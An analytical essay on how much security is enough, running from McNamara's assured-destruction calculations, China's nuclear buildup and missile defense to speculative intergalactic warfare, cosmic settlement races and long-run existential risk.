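In the 1960s the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had his staff calculate a sufficient force. Their standard was *assured destruction*, the ability to absorb a Soviet attack and still destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Alain Enthoven, who ran the office that did the calculations, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith published the results in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971):

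| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 47% | 77% |

Two hundred warheads meet the standard. The second hundred destroys another 13 percent of Soviet industry, the next two hundred only 4 percent, and the last eight hundred almost nothing. Deaths keep rising, but more slowly. The second hundred warheads add 15 million deaths, while the last eight hundred add 2.5 million per hundred.

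The calculation does not show that deterring Soviet leaders required threatening to kill a fifth of the Soviet population. The State Department's *102. Editorial Note*, from its published record of the period, quotes Enthoven and Smith describing the standard as a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense" that the president and Congress accepted. The chosen levels are close to the point where more warheads would destroy little more industry, so they may reflect that limit as much as what an enemy would fear. Others set the level far lower. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in 1958 Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany.

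A country has to own more warheads than it needs to deliver. If half would survive a first strike, and 80 percent of those would work and reach their targets, the country needs 500 to deliver 200.

### What the superpowers built

In the table below, the American figures through 1986 are rounded from declassified government counts, and the others are outside estimates. All of them leave out retired warheads.

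| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 5 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1967 | 31,300 | 8,000 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,000 |
| 2026 | 3,700 | 4,300 (in 2025) |

These totals overstate the excess, because thousands of the warheads were meant for battlefields, for shooting down bombers or for sinking submarines rather than for destroying cities. McNamara's calculation also had some effect. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 long-range missiles on land and 656 on submarines, and it kept roughly those numbers for more than a decade. But from 1970 it fitted many of the missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, and its number of long-range warheads more than doubled. McNamara had said in 1967 that the American lead in warheads was "in fact more than we require."

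The present American force is closer to his standard of 200 one-megaton warheads than it looks. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) estimates that about 1,770 warheads are deployed and 1,930 are in reserve. The area a warhead destroys grows with roughly the two-thirds power of its yield, so a 100-kiloton warhead, a common size today, destroys about a fifth of the area that a one-megaton warhead does. His standard is therefore equal to about 930 warheads of 100 kilotons. If all the deployed warheads were that size, the force would be about twice his standard, before any allowance for losses, although it has about nine times as many warheads. The numbers fell this far only after several decades and the collapse of one of the rivals.

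### Why they wanted more

The standard covered only retaliation against cities and industry, but both superpowers also aimed at each other's weapons, a practice called *counterforce*. A country that destroys enemy missiles before launch suffers less in a war. Leitenberg (2026) points out that cities and factories barely move, so the number of weapons needed against them is roughly constant, while the number needed for counterforce depends on the other side's arsenal.

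Suppose each side wants 200 warheads to aim at cities and two more for every enemy missile, and each missile carries one warhead. If one side has 200 missiles, the other needs 600, the first then needs 1,400, and the buildup never ends. If each missile carries three warheads, both sides can stop at 200 missiles, with 400 warheads for the other side's missiles and 200 for its cities. But then whichever side fires first can disarm the other, so both have reason to hide their missiles or build more.

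Fear of such a strike was another reason for large forces. If a planner assumes that one missile in ten will survive instead of one in two, the force needed to deliver 200 warheads rises from 500 to 2,500. American officials in the late 1950s feared a Soviet missile lead that turned out not to exist, and McNamara later admitted that better information would have led to a smaller American arsenal. Such fears explain a few thousand warheads more easily than tens of thousands. Leitenberg judges that each superpower had long had enough weapons to destroy the other's economy even after any plausible losses.

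Promises to allies probably explain much of the rest of the American demand for weapons. A threat to retaliate for an attack on one's own cities is easy to believe, but the United States also promised to use nuclear weapons if the larger Soviet army invaded Western Europe. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York for Paris. The United States had about 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe by the early 1970s, partly to make its promise more believable.

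Some weapons were also useful in negotiations. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan's administration defended a new ten-warhead missile, the MX, partly as leverage in arms talks. Leaders on both sides also worried that visibly inferior forces would make them look weak. That worry revives the competition for more weapons, since only one side can be ahead.

The American armed services competed as well. Air Force leaders wanted several thousand Minuteman missiles, and McNamara settled on 1,000 partly because he thought Congress would not accept fewer. It is hard to tell how much of the resulting duplication was waste, because a navy that wants a larger budget can make the same argument for submarines as one concerned with security. Submarines are a sensible precaution in case an enemy finds a way to destroy missiles on land.

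In 1991 and 1992, as the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States withdrew most of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. This suggests that a large part of its demand for weapons came from the promise to defend Europe against the Soviet army, and that this part could fall quickly.

No two nuclear powers have fought a full-scale war, though Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, as Indian and Pakistani troops did in 1999. Fear of retaliation is probably part of the reason, although a single Cold War is too little evidence to be sure. The superpowers may well have already had the protection that McNamara's staff calculated when they were still buying far more weapons than it required. Much of the excess served other aims, but both superpowers also wanted counterforce weapons and insurance against a first strike for their security, and neither need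 had an obvious limit while the rival kept building.

### Could a disarming strike succeed now?

A second-strike force limits how many weapons a state needs only if enough of the force would survive an attack. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that survival has become much harder to guarantee. Countries have protected their weapons mainly by hardening, such as putting missiles in reinforced silos, and by concealment. More accurate warheads make hardening less effective, and better satellites, drones and other sensors make hidden weapons easier to find.

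They calculate that a single American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80 percent chance by 2017. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, firing two at each of 200 silos would have left about 166 silos intact in 1985 and about 8 in 2017.

Eight surviving missiles could still destroy eight cities. The chance of destroying all 200 silos in this example is about 0.03 percent, and an attacker would also have to find the submarines and mobile launchers. The victim might launch before the warheads landed. It could also add decoys or move its missiles more often, probably for less than the attacker would spend on tracking them. An American president would need extraordinary confidence in the sensors to risk such an attack. But that may not reassure a government that expects to be the target, since it has to guess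 how confident its enemy will be in a crisis twenty years from now.

The argument has long been controversial. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, traces it to an article that Lieber and Press published more than ten years earlier, and Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas challenged the 2017 version in an exchange titled *New Era or New Error?* (2019). The argument also has trouble explaining the Cold War. In another article, Lieber and Press accept the conventional view that the later Cold War was a nuclear stalemate, and that neither superpower could have disarmed the other from the mid-1960s. Yet the Soviet arsenal grew about fivefold after that. Soviet leaders may have feared that the stalemate would not last, but they did not need 40,000 warheads to preserve it.

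Lieber and Press (2023) suggest in *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* that the United States could avoid a new arms competition by rethinking its targeting policy, including its present ban on deliberately targeting civilians. Targeting cities would bring back something like McNamara's ceiling, because the number of cities does not grow when Russia or China builds a missile. But it would make a country's restraint in buying weapons depend on an explicit threat to kill millions of people who have no say in the matter.

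The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2024), a think tank, defends counterforce. It argues that a small force aimed at cities would weaken deterrence and require an extremely expensive expansion of conventional forces. It also argues that American counterforce targeting won't cause an arms race, because Russia and China began expanding their arsenals well before the current American modernization. But American missiles had been getting more accurate for decades, so Russia and China may have been responding to that.

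### China's small arsenal, and its growth

China shows that a nuclear power can stop, at least for a while. Its premier, Zhou Enlai, said in 1957 that its nuclear force "should not be large." In the 1980s, once China could strike back at Soviet cities, its leaders judged their force sufficient and stopped building weapons and producing nuclear material for them, according to Zhang. China had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, but the two countries were close to being allies at the time. As late as 2019, China had about 290 warheads, most of them on missiles that could not reach the American mainland.

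Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China now has about 620 nuclear warheads. China has built roughly 350 new missile silos, including 320 in three desert fields, and has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of them. The warhead total is uncertain because Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's figure only by assigning as many as 160 warheads to the new silos, and China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, away from their missiles.

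Forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal have been wrong in both directions. In 1984 American intelligence thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, yet in 2020 the Pentagon still put the total in the low 200s. The current forecast of more than 1,000 by 2030 appears to extend the growth rate of 2019 to 2023, although the Pentagon has reported slower production since. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that official estimates usually run low, and quotes a former head of American nuclear forces who said China had outpaced every previous estimate. Even the 1,500 warheads the Pentagon once projected for 2035 would be less than half the present American stockpile.

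Zhang argues that China has kept its old standard and changed its main adversary. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main threat, and they set the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016. They worried most that American counterforce weapons and missile defenses could leave them unable to retaliate. Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, also find a security dilemma in Chinese debates. They call it "entangled" because it mixes nuclear and conventional forces. For example, accurate conventional missiles might destroy nuclear ones.

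In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Zhao (2024) thinks these military reasons are secondary. China did not greatly expand its arsenal after Reagan announced a plan for a missile shield in 1983, or after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and American forces have improved only gradually since. Shortly before outside researchers discovered the silos, senior Chinese experts were still calling the existing force largely credible. Zhao believes President Xi Jinping wants a larger arsenal chiefly for its political effect. Xi has called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of China's standing as a great power, and seems to expect that a stronger force will make the United States accept China's political system and treat it with more respect.

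Zhang's account can explain why China didn't react in 1983 or 2002, since the United States was not yet its main adversary. It explains less well why the Chinese experts were surprised. Zhao also argues that silos are a poor way to counter missile defense compared with missiles that can maneuver around it, but he grants that silos help against a first strike. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each of the 320 desert silos would use 640, more than a third of the warheads the United States has deployed. Kristensen and colleagues point out that China can already hide launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas, so even a large nuclear power could not prevent some of them from firing.

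If Zhang is right, China should stop adding weapons once it is confident it can retaliate against the United States. If Zhao is right, the arsenal also has to impress people, and it is much harder to say what size would be enough for that. Zhao thinks insecurity and ambition both play a part.

### How missile defense undoes sufficiency

Missile defense protects people by blocking an attack, but it also threatens the rival's ability to retaliate. McNamara's staff studied American defenses of 25 cities and of about 52, and found that even with either defense, a nuclear war would kill a very large number of Americans and Russians. In the ABM Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to defend no more than two areas each, with at most 100 interceptors in each area. Two years later they reduced the limit to one area each.

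Defenses were so limited that neither side needed more warheads to get through them. Yet the Soviet arsenal more than doubled over the next fourteen years, and the United States kept adding warheads to its missiles. Limiting defenses may be necessary for two rivals to stop building weapons, but it was not enough here.

Defenses matter most to a country with a small arsenal. Suppose a country wants ten warheads to arrive, and its enemy needs four interceptors to stop one warhead. If s is the share of its force that would survive a first strike and I is the number of interceptors, it needs

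N = (10 + I/4)/s

| Share surviving a first strike | No interceptors | 44 interceptors | 200 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 | 27 | 75 |
| 50% | 20 | 42 | 120 |
| 20% | 50 | 105 | 300 |

The United States has had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, meant mainly for North Korean missiles. Chinese planners still have reason to worry about them, because a defense too thin to stop a full attack could stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. The threat of a first strike and the threat of missile defense therefore make each other worse. If most of China's force would survive a first strike, 200 interceptors add about 60 warheads to the number China needs, but if only a fifth would survive, they add 250.

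In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger shield, now called Golden Dome, against missiles from any adversary. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system broadly meeting the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. About 60 percent of that would pay for interceptors in orbit. An interceptor must already be nearby to hit a missile during the three to five minutes its engines burn, but satellites in low orbit keep moving past. CBO therefore assumes that engaging just ten missiles at once would take 7,800 interceptors, as TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* explains. Each would last about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000.

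At $743 billion, this layer costs about $74 billion for each missile it can engage at once. Even if a rival paid a billion dollars for each additional missile, a very high price, it would spend far less than the United States would need to keep up. CBO expects that Russia or China could overwhelm the system with their current forces, but adds that they might enlarge those forces anyway to be sure. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins 2026) cites a higher estimate of $3.6 trillion from the American Enterprise Institute.

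The Pentagon says its own design will cost $185 billion over ten years. In September, the program's head, General Michael Guetlein, said the first stage, due by 2028, would use existing technology against attacks by smaller states and surprise strikes on American leaders (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). A second stage, due by 2035, would rely on newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. The smaller budget may buy a smaller shield. At a Senate hearing, also in September, Senator Angus King said nationwide coverage appeared to be "not in the cards" (Novelly, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*, 2026).

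Congress gave Golden Dome $24.4 billion in 2025 but has been less willing to fund it since. In November, a Republican-led committee used a draft bill to cut a request for about $17 billion (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The White House has asked Congress to allow another $5 billion under a stopgap budget (Aviation Week, 2026, *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed*).

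Zhang expects the size of China's buildup to depend heavily on which defenses and counterforce weapons the United States builds. A shield limited to the first stage might change little. But a missile that China orders now will probably still be in service in 2035, so Chinese planners have reason to prepare for the second stage before anyone knows whether it will work or Congress will fund it.

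## Would defense still be cheap between stars and galaxies?

A submarine's missiles can reach their targets in less than half an hour, so rivals on one planet get little warning of an attack. An attack from another star would take years to arrive, and one from another galaxy would take millions of years. A controller that held a star system or a galaxy could stop accumulating if defense at these distances took so few resources that distant rivals could not drive it out, even rivals that had kept growing. Whether defense is that easy also matters to a singleton that might one day meet aliens or breakaway colonies.

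In a 2025 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge tried to work out how a war would go if Andromeda attacked the Milky Way, 2.5 million light-years away. Rob Wiblin presented the argument in 2026 for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Each side controls all the energy and matter in its galaxy, the two are about equally strong, and neither has any useful technology left to invent. Millidge assumes that known physics holds, which rules out time travel, wormholes and anything faster than light. The essay leaves out diplomacy, spying and computer attacks. Andromeda is very close for a large galaxy, so the setup favors the attacker.

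### Beams that arrive without warning

The attackers could surround their stars with solar collectors and combine the power into one laser beam. Millidge estimates that this beam could deliver 10³⁵ watts. Blowing Earth apart takes about 2 × 10³² joules, so the beam would need about two milliseconds. Millidge gives 10 microseconds and Wiblin gives a few microseconds, but both figures are hundreds of times too short. Earth would have no warning, because nothing travels faster than the beam.

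Aiming is difficult. The attackers see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there, so their information is 5 million years old when the beam arrives. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit anyway, but an artificial habitat that changes course at random doesn't.

How much it has to move depends on how widely the attackers can spread the beam and still do damage. Suppose a habitat drifting between the stars changes its speed just after the light that the attackers will see has left it. They don't know which way it went, so they spread the whole beam over the circle of places where it might be:

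| Change in speed | Distance from the predicted position | Strength of the spread-out beam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 meter per second | 160 billion km | About 900 times sunlight at Earth |
| 10 meters per second | 1.6 trillion km | About 9 times sunlight |
| 100 meters per second | 16 trillion km | About a tenth of sunlight |

A velocity change of one meter per second is not enough, because a beam 900 times as strong as sunlight would melt many materials. A change of 100 meters per second, about the speed of a racing car, keeps the habitat safe, and the attackers have used their entire beam on one habitat among billions.

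An unsigned physics critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that the beam would spread much more than Millidge allows. All light spreads as it travels, but it spreads less from a wider transmitter. Millidge thinks a transmitter thousands of kilometers across could light up a spot a few hundred kilometers in radius. For visible light, the transmitter would have to be about 50 million kilometers across, a third of the distance from Earth to the sun. (The critique's own figure is thousands of times larger and seems far too high.) But a transmitter only 5,000 kilometers across would still destroy Earth in about seven minutes. The correction makes the weapon Millidge describes much harder to build, but it doesn't make people who live on planets safe.

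### Projectiles and fleets

Attackers could also throw solid objects at a large fraction of the speed of light. A projectile that fast needs no explosive, and unlike a beam, it can carry sensors and steer toward a moving target. But it arrives after the light from its launch. At 0.9 of light speed, the delay is about 280,000 years (Millidge and Wiblin say 250,000). Increasing the speed to 0.99 of light speed cuts the delay to about 25,000 years and takes less than five times as much energy.

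The defenders get all of that time only if they notice the launch, which might be hard to distinguish from other activity in a busy galaxy. A projectile at 0.9 of light speed follows closely behind its own light, so if the defenders first see it a light-year away, they have only 41 days before it arrives. Millidge expects defenders to watch space far outside their galaxy, and perhaps to spread dust along the likely routes to damage projectiles and make them glow.

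Defenders can deflect a projectile instead of destroying it. If a laser pushes it sideways by one meter per second three weeks before impact, it misses by about 1,800 kilometers, enough to spare a habitat though not a planet. The projectile will try to steer back, so the defenders also have to blind its sensors or keep deflecting it until it runs out of fuel. The critique's objection is that deflecting a million-ton projectile would take a lot of energy, about 10²⁰ joules. But launching it at 0.9 of light speed takes more than 10²⁶ joules, so even by the critique's figure, the attacker uses about a million times as much energy as the defender for each projectile the defender finds. The harder problem is finding nearly all of them when they come in coordinated waves, split into smaller pieces and travel among decoys.

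Attackers who want to take territory, rather than wreck it, must carry enough fuel to slow down when they arrive. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) gives a formula for the mass this requires. At 0.9 of light speed, a ship with a perfect rocket, which turns all its fuel into light, would need a mass of 4.4 kilograms for each kilogram delivered. A ship with a fusion rocket would need about 240,000 kilograms. At half of light speed, the fusion ship would need only about 100 kilograms, but the defenders could then have 2.5 million years to prepare.

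An invading ship could save fuel by braking with a magnetic sail, which drags against the thin gas in space. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge points out that the drag would give off radiation in every direction, while a braking rocket would point its exhaust at the defenders. With either method, a large fleet might be visible for thousands of years as it slowed. It would then face the industry of a whole galaxy, with its own supplies millions of years away. Millidge thinks invasion makes sense only after a long bombardment, and then with small self-copying probes that hide in the wreckage and build up their strength.

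Millidge concludes that attackers would probably use more resources than they could gain. Even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would end up with more of them by staying in its own galaxy.

### The price of being hard to hit

This conclusion applies only to defenders who have prepared, and the preparations are extensive:

- They take the hydrogen out of their stars and divide it among billions of habitats, each with fuel for billions of years and an orbit that shifts at random.
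- They keep telescopes and outposts throughout the galaxy and far beyond its edge.
- They spread lasers widely enough to deflect projectiles from any direction, and keep forces ready to destroy any self-copying probe that gets through.
- They hide spare industry, and weapons that could bombard the attackers in return.

Defenders also have to do without dense, fixed centers. This may be a serious loss for a civilization of digital minds, because a mind spread over a large region has to wait for signals to cross it. They cannot build such centers in peacetime and scatter when danger appears, because a laser beam gives no warning. They also could not tell whether someone was building the weapon, since the same lasers can carry power between stars in peacetime.

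There is probably a security ceiling, a point beyond which more protection isn't worth the resources, but the controller has to maintain the protection it has as long as a rival might exist. Keeping every habitat moving takes a roughly constant share of its resources, since twice as many habitats burn twice as much fuel. Watching the border takes a falling share as the territory grows, because a territory with a thousand times the volume has only a hundred times the surface. In the contest model, defense took so many resources because it had to grow with the rival's arms, but neither of these tasks does. Lasers do have to keep up with the rival's projectiles. But if deflecting a projectile takes a millionth of the resources needed to launch it, a rival as rich as the defender could make the defender use only a millionth of its resources on deflection. Millidge expects a prepared defender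 to need only a fairly small fraction of its resources to survive a bombardment, but doesn't estimate that fraction.

### Neighboring stars

Defense takes more resources as the distance shrinks. If the attacker controls the nearest star system to the sun, about 4.4 light-years away, the information used to aim its beam is less than nine years old when the beam arrives. A projectile traveling at 0.9 of light speed arrives only six months after the light from its launch.

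A single star provides far less power than a galaxy, but the attacker has a much smaller region to search. To weaken the beam to a tenth of sunlight, as in the last row of the earlier table, a habitat would have to change its speed by about 3.4 kilometers per second every nine years, instead of 100 meters per second every few million years. With a good fusion rocket, it would burn nearly two-thirds of its mass in about 90,000 years. This is a harsh test, since it assumes the attacker turns the full power of its star on one habitat, but it shows why Millidge finds attack and defense much more evenly matched between stars, with only a small advantage for the defender.

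Defense that takes few resources therefore suits a ruler that already holds a whole galaxy much better than one that shares a galaxy with others. But light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so the ruler of a galaxy would have to trust distant guards whose answers to its questions would take tens of thousands of years to arrive.

### Surprise, anonymity and fear

Gwern Branwen argues in *Colder Wars* that war in space favors surprise attack even more than nuclear war does. An attacker could hide among the icy bodies at the edge of a rival's star system and send one toward the inhabited planets. The Kuiper Belt, the region beyond Neptune, has about 70,000 such bodies more than 100 kilometers across, and many more objects lie farther out. An attacker could also darken an asteroid with soot and throw it from another star system. Branwen adds that blowing up the projectile would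 not help, because a billion tons of ice moving at half the speed of light has the same mass after it shatters.

That last point holds for an explosion just before impact. If defenders break up the asteroid a year earlier and the pieces drift apart at 10 meters per second, they spread so widely that only about one part in 2,400 hits Earth. Branwen also says that defenders can see a fleet coming from far away, dig in deeply and use oceans to absorb the heat of lasers, and that a large defensive laser guided by telescopes would probably beat any plausible fleet. But an asteroid could carry its own lasers, which would need to protect it only until it struck. Branwen admits that it isn't clear who would win, and assumes the worst.

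Much of the disagreement between Branwen and Millidge comes from their different assumptions about what the defender is protecting. Branwen pictures people on a planet, which cannot dodge. Millidge agrees that planets are nearly indefensible against an advanced enemy, and thinks people should move at least part of their civilization away from them. A civilization like ours would therefore be in great danger from a hostile neighbor until it had spread out. Wiblin is reassured that nobody has destroyed Earth in the past billion years, although its life has been visible from other galaxies for much of that time.

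Branwen's more lasting objection is that an attacker in space could escape retaliation. Investigators can trace a nuclear bomb by its launch path or fallout, so a country that used one would expect retaliation. A rock from the victim's own outer system carries no trace of who pushed it, and an attacker could steal one from a third party to misdirect the blame. This weakens any defense that depends on punishing the attacker, but not one that depends on being hard to hit. The problem matters most within a galaxy, where there might be thousands of suspects.

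Torres, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, argued in 2018 that settling space would bring back Hobbes's state of war. People who spread out would evolve into many species with different cultures, religions and politics. When these species weren't fighting, they would "wallow in perpetual anxiety" about one another. Torres also imagined weapons that could destroy whole galaxies.

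The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns, and Ćirković expects it to take tens or hundreds of millions of years. Millidge's beam would similarly have to run for about 190 million years. Ćirković also thinks that defenders of a star system would have an overwhelming advantage in scouting, supply and concentrating their forces. They could destroy whatever an invader came to steal, and billions of undefended stars would be easier to take.

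The reply addresses the weapon better than it addresses the fear between species. Ćirković expects our descendants to lose the aggression that natural selection gave us, but a security dilemma can arise even between peaceful species if they are unsure of one another. Undefended stars also offer only temporary reassurance, because settlers will eventually claim them.

Sandberg also treats settled territory as safe, partly because its owner could turn matter into waste heat rather than let an invader have it. This should deter an attacker that wants resources, since it would lose whatever it had put into the attack. It should do less to deter an attacker that fears its rival and wants it gone, because a rival that burns its own stars is partly destroying itself. Two mature galactic civilizations that understood their defenses would have little to fear from each other, but a mature civilization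 might fear a young one that would someday be its equal. Millidge thinks the young one would take far fewer resources to destroy, which gives the older one a reason to attack early, as Germany's leaders thought they had against Russia in 1914.

The critique also objects that the result assumes equal rivals. A side with a billion-year head start might send more projectiles than the other could track. Hiding is difficult for both sides, because billions of scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as one dense center doing the same work. That heat shows an attacker where the civilization is, but not where a particular habitat will be millions of years later. The critique still concludes that defense probably wins between galaxies.

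Unknown physics is a larger gap. If wormholes can exist, an attacker could send one end of a wormhole ahead on a small probe and then bring an army through it, which would cancel most of the defender's advantage from distance. Nobody knows how likely such a surprise is.

### A race for empty territory

If nobody can conquer a settled galaxy, whoever settles it first may keep it forever. Wiblin calls this settlement period a "cosmic land grab" and expects it to determine almost entirely who owns what in the long run. So even a controller that has given up on conquest has a strong reason to settle galaxies quickly.

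In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) modeled where such a hurry might lead. In his model, space is mostly empty, with scattered oases such as stars. Colonists land at an oasis, build up its industry, and then launch "seeds" toward others. Nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before arriving, and the first seed to land keeps it. Hanson ignores differences in how hard oases are to defend, so settled territory is in effect safe.

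Suppose a colony launches N seeds and, on average, one in A survives the journey, leaving N/A successors. If N/A is 10 at the frontier, some colonies can launch earlier, before they have grown as much, or build faster seeds that perish more often. They might leave only two successors each, but their descendants reach the empty oases first and become the new frontier. Others can then outrun them in the same way, and this stops only when N/A falls to 1. Each frontier colony then settles one other oasis on average, however many seeds it launches, and has sacrificed the rest of its growth for speed.

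Hanson calculates how many resources colonists would spend on protecting their seeds if the risk of destruction were the same at every point of the journey. If only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives, making the seeds twice as tough would let one in a million survive. A colony would therefore accept a seed that took almost a million times as many resources to make. Hanson expects few people to stay long behind the frontier, which might leave large regions with most of their resources unused.

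In this model, the frontier fills with colonists who hurry because the others fall behind, so no colonist has to be greedy or afraid. Rendall makes a similar argument about the great powers. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) discusses how large an advantage "Locusts," who care only about expanding, would have over "Eudaimonians," who turn star systems into good places to live. In a 1998 email exchange, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions and not in their interiors. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said it would take a model to find out.

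The Locusts' advantage may be small if probes can fly straight to distant galaxies. The selection Hanson describes needs many generations of colonies, and Sandberg points out that long-range settlement would have only a few. Such flights might also take little matter. With perfect engines, sending 500 tons, the heaviest payload Sandberg mentions, at 99.5 percent of light speed would use up about 100,000 tons of matter, including the probe, its braking fuel and the launch energy. Sending one probe to each of a billion galaxies would take between one and two millionths of the Moon's mass, and sending a thousand spares to each would take about 0.14 percent. Real engines would need more, but these amounts are a tiny part of the matter in a single star system.

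People debating the question online in 2026 disagreed about whether the race would keep using so few resources. Some thought a very small fraction of resources would be enough to reach nearly the highest possible speed, so burning more would gain almost nothing. Others replied that a controller could put more resources into extra ships and armed escorts instead of speed, and that colonies along the way would find new targets.

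In the earlier contest model, suppose two controllers each own half of a galaxy and compete for an empty one worth 1, with each getting a share in proportion to what it spends. Each spends a quarter of the prize's value, which is half of everything it owned. They then divide the new galaxy equally, which they could have done without spending anything.

This result holds only if spending more keeps increasing a side's share. A physical limit on speed would weaken that effect. Thin gas between the stars heats a fast probe, and Sandberg calculates that a one-meter cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7 percent of light speed. A slender probe could go faster, but dust would damage it. Once both sides' probes travel at the limit, spending more doesn't make them arrive sooner, though it may still improve their odds of surviving the trip.

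Such a limit would reduce the resources spent on the race, but it would not make the race fairer. Sandberg finds that when two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, the richer one takes everything by sending a slightly faster probe to every target its rival chooses. The weaker group has reason to launch early and in secret, but leaving with poor technology also puts it at a disadvantage. Over a billion light-years, a gain in speed of one billionth of the speed of light is worth waiting a year for. Both groups might therefore wait until their technology stopped improving, and the outcome would then depend on which was richer by that time. If industry in space doubled every year, a group with a five-year head start would be 32 times as rich as its rival.

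A controller that cared only about safety might need to enter this race, though it would not need to win. Suppose an attacker needs a thousand times the defender's resources to succeed. The owner of one galaxy could then hold off a rival with several hundred, but not one with a million. If a billion galaxies were within reach and a single rival might take all the others, the safety-minded controller would want about a million of its own. If an attacker needed a million times the defender's resources, the controller would want about a thousand. These figures don't include the effects of distance, which makes it hard for a rival with widely scattered galaxies to combine its forces and will eventually put most galaxies out of one another's reach. The controller's demand for territory is finite, unlike the desire for "power after power" that Hobbes described, but it could still be very large.

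Hanson (2008) argues that how our descendants treat their environment depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. The natural time for rivals to agree on how to divide the empty galaxies is before anyone leaves. If one of them then breaks the agreement by secretly launching probes at the highest possible speed, and the others find out a year later, nothing they send can overtake those probes. By the time their ships arrive, the violator may have been building defenses for a year. If defense takes few resources, those defenses would protect whatever the violator had taken.

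## Do these arrangements end the need for guarding, or only lower its cost?

A controller that settled its galaxies early and fortified them well would still have to hold them for a very long time. A constant risk of one in a million per year gives about a 63 percent chance of failure within a million years. The cumulative risk can be much lower if the annual risk keeps falling. For example, if the risk is 1 percent in the first century and halves each century after that, the chance of failure over all future time is about 2 percent.

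The risk can fall more slowly than that, but some declines are too slow. The table compares four paths, where n is the number of the century. The last column shows how much extra protection each path would require after a billion years, using the earlier spending model with exponential returns and k = 1.

| Risk in century n | Total over a million years | Total over a billion years | Extra units of spending by then |
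|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Near-certain failure | Near-certain failure | 0 |
| 1%/n | 9% | 15% | 16 |
| 1%/n² | 1.6% | 1.6% | 32 |
| 1%, then halving each century | 2% | 2% | 6.9 million |

If the risk in year n is 1%/n, the total risk keeps growing forever, though very slowly. If it is 1%/n², the total levels off. The extra protection this requires costs little only if risk falls exponentially as spending rises. If risk falls slowly, keeping to the 1%/n² path would take about 100 trillion times the original spending after a billion years.

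The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting another billion years, a constant risk of extinction would have to be below about two in a million per century. Many writers on the subject put the present risk at 15 to 20 percent. People alive today can reduce the risk in their own century and perhaps in the next few, but they have much less influence over risks a million centuries away. Thorstad therefore treats survival as a coordination problem between generations, each of which has to keep up the effort.

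### What could make the risk fall

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that once a risky technology exists, further progress can lower the total risk in two ways. It brings protective technologies sooner, and it makes people richer. Richer people are willing to pay more for safety because extra consumption matters less to them, while survival matters as much as before. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this change a "pivot to safety." A rich society might then spend a growing share of its income on protection even if the dangers were no worse, because it had few better uses for the money.

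*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that this may not happen if rivals fail to coordinate. It also warns that advanced AI systems might have their values fixed before anyone realizes that growth is adding to the risk, and might then never respond to it. That would be a serious problem for a singleton whose guards never change their goals. Another objection from Thorstad appears in *Summary*, a digest of the paper *High risk, low reward*. An early version of the growth argument assumes that consumption causes the danger. If new technology causes it instead, a richer society's willingness to consume less gives no strong reason to expect the risk to fall.

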